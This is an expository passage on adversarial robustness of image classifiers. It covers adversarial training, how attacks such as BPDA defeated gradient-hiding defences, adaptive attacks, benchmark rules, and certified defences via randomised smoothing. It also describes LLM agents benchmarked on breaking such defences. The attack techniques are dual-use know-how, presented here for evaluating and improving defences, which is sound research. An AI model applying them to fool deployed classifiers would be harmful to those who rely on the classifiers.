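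An attacker can also change the object itself. In the same year, Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern designed to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle. They had full access to the network and optimised the pattern over simulated views of the turtle. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, as another wrong class in 16, and correctly in 2.

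## Training networks to resist attacks, and checking that they do

The most dependable way to make a network resist adversarial examples is adversarial training, which generates new ones from the training images at every step and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Bunzel (2026) compares in *VanillaBench* have an average robust accuracy of 46.69% at a budget of 4/255, compared with 0% for a standard ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs, they are on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate than the same architectures with standard training. Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most stopped only the usual attacks and failed against better ones.

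### Adversarial training step by step

Standard training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget ε:

minimise over θ the average over all (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct class and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation is an attack on a network with fixed weights, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the true maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it. PGD only approximates the maximum, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee this.

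For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, one training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, cropped and flipped as usual.
2. Attack each image with seven steps of PGD from a random start, moving each colour value by 2 levels per step.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the altered images. The next time a photograph comes up, attack it again, because the weights have changed.

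Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although new weights may make a different perturbation the worst one. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this when the loss is smooth: a small weight change that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because ReLUs are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

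The method takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the seven attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. At that rate, the 90 epochs of ImageNet training that produced PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights would take about as much computation as 720 ordinary epochs.

Mądry's team used this method to train a ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels. With standard training, the same architecture reaches 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

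| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The attack used in training has to be strong. When the team trained with FGSM at this budget, the network learned to recognise the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD on MNIST predicted the same class for every digit, even though they could learn to classify unmodified digits. The team attributes this to the more complicated boundary needed between two classes, which has to avoid a whole box around each training image instead of a single point.

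Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Mądry's MNIST network, trained against changes of up to 0.3, loses accuracy sharply when the changes are slightly larger. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar limit for ResNet-50. They continued training three ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s on photographs, about half of which had partly transparent geometric patterns laid over them. The resulting networks handled patterns of new shapes but not patterns in new colours.

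### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) noted that researchers had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet scale. *RobustBench* listed 63 leaderboard entries for CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm and only six for ImageNet. The networks it offered for download were all variants of ResNet and Wide ResNet.

The early ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks were much less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. According to Bunzel, the leaderboard's entries from 2019 and 2020 average 62.56% and 60.25% on clean images, compared with 76.13% for PyTorch's older ResNet-50. The average rose to 72.64% for entries from 2022 and 77.35% for those from 2024. The later entries also use newer architectures, so better training is only part of the reason for the rise. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison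 is a transformer with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Because adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy, many researchers looked for defences without these drawbacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what the team call obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but attacks could no longer find them by following the gradient. The team defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two, whose reported results held up, were both forms of adversarial training.

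Rounding is a simple way to hide a gradient. If a program rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives the image, changing a value by one level usually has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. The network still misclassifies the image if enough values cross a rounding threshold.

The team calls its solution Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack applies the real rounding when it computes the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but after many steps the attack still reaches an adversarial example.

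Chuan Guo and colleagues defended a ResNet-50 by transforming its input, for example by compressing the image as a JPEG or rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. Their best defences kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tried. Athalye's team reproduced this result with Inception v3, then reduced accuracy under the strongest defence to 0%.

Randomness can also hide a gradient, because a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. Cihang Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random, and Inception v3 was still 32.8% accurate under their strongest attack. They thought it would be computationally impossible to run an attack over many more random choices. Athalye's team averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices, the method used for the 3D-printed turtle, and accuracy fell to 0%.

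Some defences first clean up the image with a long calculation, which can make gradients vanish or explode when they are computed back through it. PixelDefend uses a second neural network to make an image look more typical of the training data. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% against changes of up to about 8/255. Athalye's team reduced this to 9% by skipping the cleaning step when computing gradients.

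Adding a defence of this kind to adversarial training can make the network less robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones showing which thresholds the value exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Athalye's team reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training alone achieves. The training had used an attack too weak to find many adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

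Athalye and his co-authors list five signs of a hidden gradient:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the weights work better than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

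These signs can expose a bad test, but their absence does not prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences hide the gradient without showing these signs.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Almost no defence papers included such an attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than an undefended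 network.

The developers of the defences had often tested them with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had given their attack a loss that could reach its maximum without causing an error. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. They typically found the one or two parts of a defence that mattered and chose a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to causing an error. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

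One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient becomes useless. The developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, mostly because of Square Attack, which uses no gradients. When the leaderboard's organisers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

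### The leaderboard's rules

The leaderboard's organisers wanted a standard test, so they excluded the kinds of network on which standard attacks are known to fail. According to *RobustBench*, an entry must meet three technical conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must not generally be zero, which rules out defences based on rounding.
- It must give the same output every time it receives the same image, which rules out randomness.
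- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because attacks cannot easily compute gradients through one.

Developers must also publish a paper describing their method and share the trained weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on an entry, and the leaderboard then shows the lower accuracy next to AutoAttack's. The organisers accept that their rules may exclude a good defence, because they value reliable scores over including every idea.

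MeanSparse modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations of its features around their average, but its apparent gains on two datasets disappeared once attacks took the modification into account. Under AutoAttack, a large Wide ResNet with MeanSparse has 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest figure in *VanillaBench*. The RobustBench leaderboard now lists an adaptive attack that reduces this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, a RobustBench entry with MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66%.

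Thorough testing takes a lot of compute. To reduce it, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and only some of AutoAttack's attacks, and reports accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. Compute also affects comparisons between attacks, since an attack may look stronger only because it ran for longer. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes. AttackBench also scores the best perturbation an attack found, whereas many libraries return the last one.

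### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A recent dispute shows how hard robustness is to measure, even for specialists. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that a ResNet-152 without adversarial training reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. The reported CIFAR-100 result was about 5 percentage points higher than that of the best dedicated method.

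The defence first turns each image into four versions, with sides of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise and small random changes to each version, enlarges them all to the same size and feeds them to the network together as a stack. It then chooses the class by combining predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car may leave earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

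The defence combines the layers' scores with a voting rule called CrossMax. The rule first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest score is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the class's highest score from any layer is also 0. For each class, it then takes a middle-ranking score across the layers, such as the third-highest, and picks the class for which this score is highest. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers at once, whereas simple averaging would let one badly fooled layer decide the vote.

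The defence also passed an informal test. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images to raise the score of a particular class, the changes looked like that class to people. Other researchers had seen this in adversarially trained networks but not in standard ones, so the result suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original tests had been too weak. When they replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed a nearby adversarial example for every image, the original attack found it only 60% of the time. They then trained the defence with its public code and built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

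| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a copy that averages the votes, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The second and last changes to the attack caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10. Attacking a copy without CrossMax helped because CrossMax was hiding the gradient. The final figures are uncertain by a few points because so few images were used, but the overall drop is far too large to be chance. The result also shows that meaningful-looking gradients are not evidence of robustness.

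The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and could grow to 160/255 after 20. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected attack. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

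The dispute is not fully settled. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses 54 layers of ResNet-152, though 20% would still be less than half the accuracy originally claimed. Zhang and colleagues used the public code because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger models.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Like the network, they mostly saw a road in the altered picture of a house and a mountain in the altered picture of the sea. Two images are weak evidence, and Zhang's team found that only some of their perturbations looked like the new class. But the usual score is based on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows, which is sometimes false for CIFAR's tiny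 images.

### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks require expert work on each defence, so researchers have tried to automate them with language models. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *AutoAdvExBench*, in which an AI agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples.

The benchmark has 51 real implementations of defences and 24 exercises from a course on testing robustness. For the real implementations, the team searched about 612,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code could not be made to run, even after hours of work, which left 46 papers. The exercises also use known defences, but with clean code written for students.

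The ICML 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet only 13%. In the earlier experiments by Carlini and colleagues, giving an agent the published paper on how to break a defence hardly helped, so a lack of ideas was not the only difficulty. Messy research code was probably another.

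These results weaken the view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Much more capable models have appeared since, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do today. But an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence works.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of the same architecture with standard training. Bunzel added that figure for 186 networks on the leaderboard, using a related architecture's accuracy when none had been published for the exact architecture.

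| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in the maximum norm | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in the Euclidean norm | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 in the maximum norm | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 in the maximum norm | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

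For CIFAR-100, the loss falls to 13.96 points if the comparison includes only the ten networks with an exact match. All 30 ImageNet networks have an exact match, but the loss also depends on how the standard network was trained. Bunzel used PyTorch's older weights, and the newer ones would make the loss 4.7 points larger for any robust ResNet-50. Individual ImageNet networks range from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39.

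*RobustBench* found that most robust CIFAR-10 networks are underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than the probabilities they assign to their answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for a standard network, although a simple rescaling of the scores removes much of the difference. Robustness also varies by class and is especially poor for deer under the maximum norm.

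In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on one dataset and continue training it on another. Hadi Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet networks often did better than standard ones after such retraining, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Researchers disagree about whether robust networks must be less accurate or just need more data and capacity. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be inherent in the data, in which case better training would not remove it.

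An artificial example illustrates their argument. Suppose one feature matches the true class in 95% of images, and no permitted change can alter it. Another 10,000 features each favour the true class by only 0.03 on average, with independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average indicates the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each feature's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average of all 10,000 wrong 99.9% of the time.

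A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. A classifier can do better on clean images only by also using the weak features, which the attacker controls. An attacked image whose reliable feature is right looks exactly like a clean image of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong, so no classifier can label both correctly. In this example, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

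The example proves that such a trade-off is possible, but not that photographs have the same structure as the example. Experiments show a trade-off when the network and dataset are fixed. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a setting that controls the emphasis on robustness. Raising this setting increased robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in both networks.

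With more data and larger networks, however, both clean and robust accuracy have risen. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry's network had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017. The best entry in *RobustBench*, from 2021, had 92.23% and 66.56% with additional training images. The current best entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. Much of the early loss of accuracy therefore came from too little data and capacity, not from a fixed limit. Some loss remains, since the best standard networks score 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

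Combining networks can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and a standard classifier, has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench*, at about 95.2%.

### How far scaling can go

The leading network on CIFAR-10 is a Wide ResNet with 94 layers. It comes from a 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues of how robustness grows with network size and the amount of data. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, its training used 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it in first place in June 2026.

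The network misclassifies 6.3% of CIFAR-10 test images without any attack, and another 20% only when an attacker changes them by up to 8/255. Most of its errors under attack are therefore on images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

Bartoldson's team predicted that further scaling would raise robust accuracy only to about 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people, according to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of the study. This fits what Fort's audience saw, and it means 100% may not be a sensible goal at this budget. The prediction is for CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide and the budget is twice the one used for ImageNet, so it does not show where robust accuracy would level off for the larger photographs that ResNet-50 classifies.

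## Geometric theories and mathematical guarantees

An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can fool a standard ResNet-50 on every photograph it classifies correctly. Some researchers try to explain this weakness through the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where most points can lie close to a set that contains very few of them. Their theories fit measurements on simple data and on many trained networks, but nobody has shown which geometric property causes the weakness. Other researchers build classifiers with certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the classifier's answer on a given image. The certificates available for ImageNet apply only to specially built classifiers, and they mostly cover far less than 4/255 for changes spread over the whole image.

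### Why rare errors can be close to most points

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that contains a fixed share of the points. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, for any choice of pole.

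Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere. These errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around a pole. To contain 1% of the points, the cap must extend down to a height of 2.33/√n above the equator, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions. The average point is therefore at most about 0.10 from an error, however the errors are arranged.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this argument to an artificial task. The classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

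Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse normal function as in Ford's noise calculation.

In 500 dimensions, a small ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer's team then ran PGD, keeping each altered point on its own sphere so that its true class could not change. The attack found errors an average of 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The team also trained 60 networks of three designs. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the nearest errors were about as far away as the theorem allows, so no other classifier with the same error rate could have been much more robust.

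The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, so it does not make adversarial examples inevitable. One of the three designs classifies every point correctly if 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. After training on one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The effects of too-large and too-small coefficients cancel out for a random point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving a point in directions where they do not.

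Gilmer's team also started training from a perfect solution, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The average cross-entropy loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* reports that a different method gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres, so the difficulty on this task comes partly from the usual way of training.

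### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument in 2018 to classifiers that make no errors at all. They treated an image with n colour values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, the share of that class's images that it either gets wrong or will get wrong after a change of Euclidean norm ε is at least

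1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class, scaled so that a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%, and a change of norm 1 is very small for a large image.

Real photographs of a class are spread unevenly over the cube. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, containing all the images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, the average volume was about exp(−1.82 × 12,288), a decimal point followed by more than 9,700 zeros. The density U is then so high that Shafahi's bound gives no information until ε reaches about 84, which is more than the distance of about 45 between two images of random noise at this resolution.

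These volume estimates are rough, because the team had only a few hundred original photographs per class and made the rest by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. But the gap is so large that a moderate error would not change the conclusion about the bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the result for spheres as a warning about geometry, not a proof about real images.

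A robust classifier may be possible when images of a class occupy so little space, but only if the classes are also far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel's team could not measure this separation, so the theorems do not determine whether a classifier could resist small changes to photographs.

### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's law of robustness (2021) connects sensitivity to the number of parameters in a model. It uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training examples of d values each so closely that it also fits some of the random noise in their labels. Leaving out constants, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

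√(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit the labels of n training examples, but a smooth fit needs about nd, where d is the input dimension. The proof assumes that the inputs concentrate like points on a high-dimensional sphere, the labels contain noise, and the weights are not extremely large.

For ImageNet, n is 1.28 million and d is 150,528, so nd is about 190 billion. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, which puts the bound at about 87 and suggests that the network is thousands of times too small for a smooth fit. But if photographs varied in only about 20 independent ways, nd would be 25.6 million, almost exactly the number of parameters in ResNet-50, and the law would not rule out a smooth fit.

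The law's practical meaning therefore depends on the effective dimension of photographs, which is probably far lower than the pixel count. The law also shows only that the output changes steeply somewhere, not that it does so near every photograph. A larger network could fit the data more smoothly, but training may not find that fit.

### Perceptual manifolds

The theories so far concern the dimension of the data or of the input. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters is that of a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence. For a class c, it contains every image x with

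p(c | x) > p₀.

The team set p₀ to 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The manifold for "cat" includes ordinary photographs of cats and any noise pattern that the network confidently labels "cat".

To draw each sample, the team starts from a new image of random colour values and raises the log-probability of the class in small gradient steps until the probability passes p₀. This is similar to PGD, but without a budget.

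The participation ratio summarises how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, whereas variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, is about 20 for photographs of one ImageNet class and over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the perceptual manifold of a standard ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it is about 10 for the photographs and 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard Wide ResNet. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network. CLIP, an image-text model, gave over 135,000 dimensions for both "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters.

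Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because such a manifold fills nearly all of image space, so that every image is close to the manifold of every class. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

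where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat. In each of them, the image and the centre of the ellipsoid are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid already covers R of that distance.

In simulations with the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Even the lower figure is larger than the scale of an actual attack. It corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 7.1, while a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of only 1.7.

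### Correlation and cause

The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds that are farther from a random image. Salvatore's team confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

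Samples from most of the manifolds look like noise, but people can recognise the deer, dog and horse samples from one network with 71.07% robust accuracy. The participation ratios for these three classes were between 80 and 140, still about ten times the ratio for real photographs.

The correlation is clear, but the causal claim is weaker because both measurements come from the same search, which starts from random noise that varies equally in all directions. If the search ends after a short distance, the samples are still mostly noise and so automatically have a high participation ratio. The high dimension and the short distance may therefore both result from a standard network becoming confident close to almost any starting point.

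Standard networks often assign at least 95% confidence to the correct class of a CIFAR-10 photograph, while robust networks typically assign 60 to 70%. The fixed confidence threshold of 90% therefore selects fairly ordinary images for a standard network but exceptional ones for a robust network, which could explain part of the difference in dimension.

Finally, the robust networks all came from variants of adversarial training, which may lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. None was trained specifically to lower the dimension. A direct test would lower it by some other method and then attack the resulting network.

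Work on image resolution gives an independent check. Malekzadeh Goradel's team trained 192 networks on the same photographs at four sizes, using four architectures, three datasets, and either standard training or one of three defences. They then searched for the smallest change that fooled each network on each image. For ResNet-50 on 30 kinds of food, the table shows the root mean square change per colour value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, converted from the team's results.

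| Image size in pixels | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.94 levels | 4.5 levels |
| 128 × 128 | 0.56 | 3.1 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| 400 × 400 | 0.33 | 1.9 |

Larger images need smaller changes per value, as the geometric theories would suggest, but the result depends on the measure. For the network with standard training, the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation rises from about 0.41 to 0.91, because the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest.

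An adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstands larger input changes at 400 by 400 pixels than a standard one does at 64 by 64. Adversarial training therefore matters more than the number of input values, which cannot by itself be the main cause of sensitivity to small changes. This supports Salvatore and colleagues' view that the relevant property belongs to the trained network, though the resolution study did not measure perceptual manifolds.

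Malekzadeh Goradel's team also compared attacks that aim for any error with attacks that aim for a chosen class. On the adversarially trained food classifier, reaching a chosen class required 3.6 times the mean squared change at the smallest size and 2.6 times at the largest. These modest increases are consistent with the idea that every class's manifold is close to every image. The team leaves open whether the underlying cause is geometry, the distribution of photographs or the design of the networks.

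### Randomised smoothing

A certificate does not depend on knowing why adversarial examples exist. In principle, a program could prove that a network's answer is stable by treating the network and the perturbation budget as a system of constraints. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. By 2019, exact methods could handle networks with about 100,000 activations, but the first convolution of ResNet-50 alone produces 802,816.

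Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by certifying a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Others had proposed the method, but with weaker guarantees.

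The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose that the network answers A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of an image, and that an attacker moves the image by δ. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that answer A with probability p_A before the move, the worst is one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, because its B answers lie exactly where the cloud gains the most weight. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. After the move, the share of A answers is

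Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, if p_B is the share of the runner-up, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Ford's team used essentially the same formula to estimate how far an image is from the nearest error, but had to assume a flat boundary. In Cohen and colleagues' method, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee, but only for the majority vote, not the network inside it. They also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

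Suppose that σ is 0.5, and that 90% of the noisy copies receive the leading class and 10% the runner-up. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

No change with a Euclidean norm below 0.64 can alter the classifier's answer. If an attacker changes all 150,528 colour values equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.4/255, to each value, which is a tenth of the usual limit for ImageNet attacks. It covers larger changes when fewer values are altered, such as a change of four brightness levels to any 1,600 values.

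Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training the network on noisy images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The last column converts each radius to the maximum norm.

| Euclidean radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed change to every value |
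|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. Certifying one image requires running the network thousands to tens of thousands of times. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that, for this reason, most studies of smoothing have used at most 1,000 test images. Since the shares p_A and p_B are estimated from random samples, each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%.

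### Denoising before smoothing

Smoothing works only if the network classifies noisy images well, which an ordinary ResNet-50 does not. Researchers can avoid retraining it by removing most of the noise before the image reaches it, usually with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The guarantee still holds because the proof applies to any function that assigns a class to a noisy copy, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

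With this method, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 in 2022, 22 percentage points more than Cohen's team. Noise still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses BEiT, a transformer with 88.6% accuracy on these images, but one version of its method reaches 70%, 60% and 48% at the three noise levels tested.

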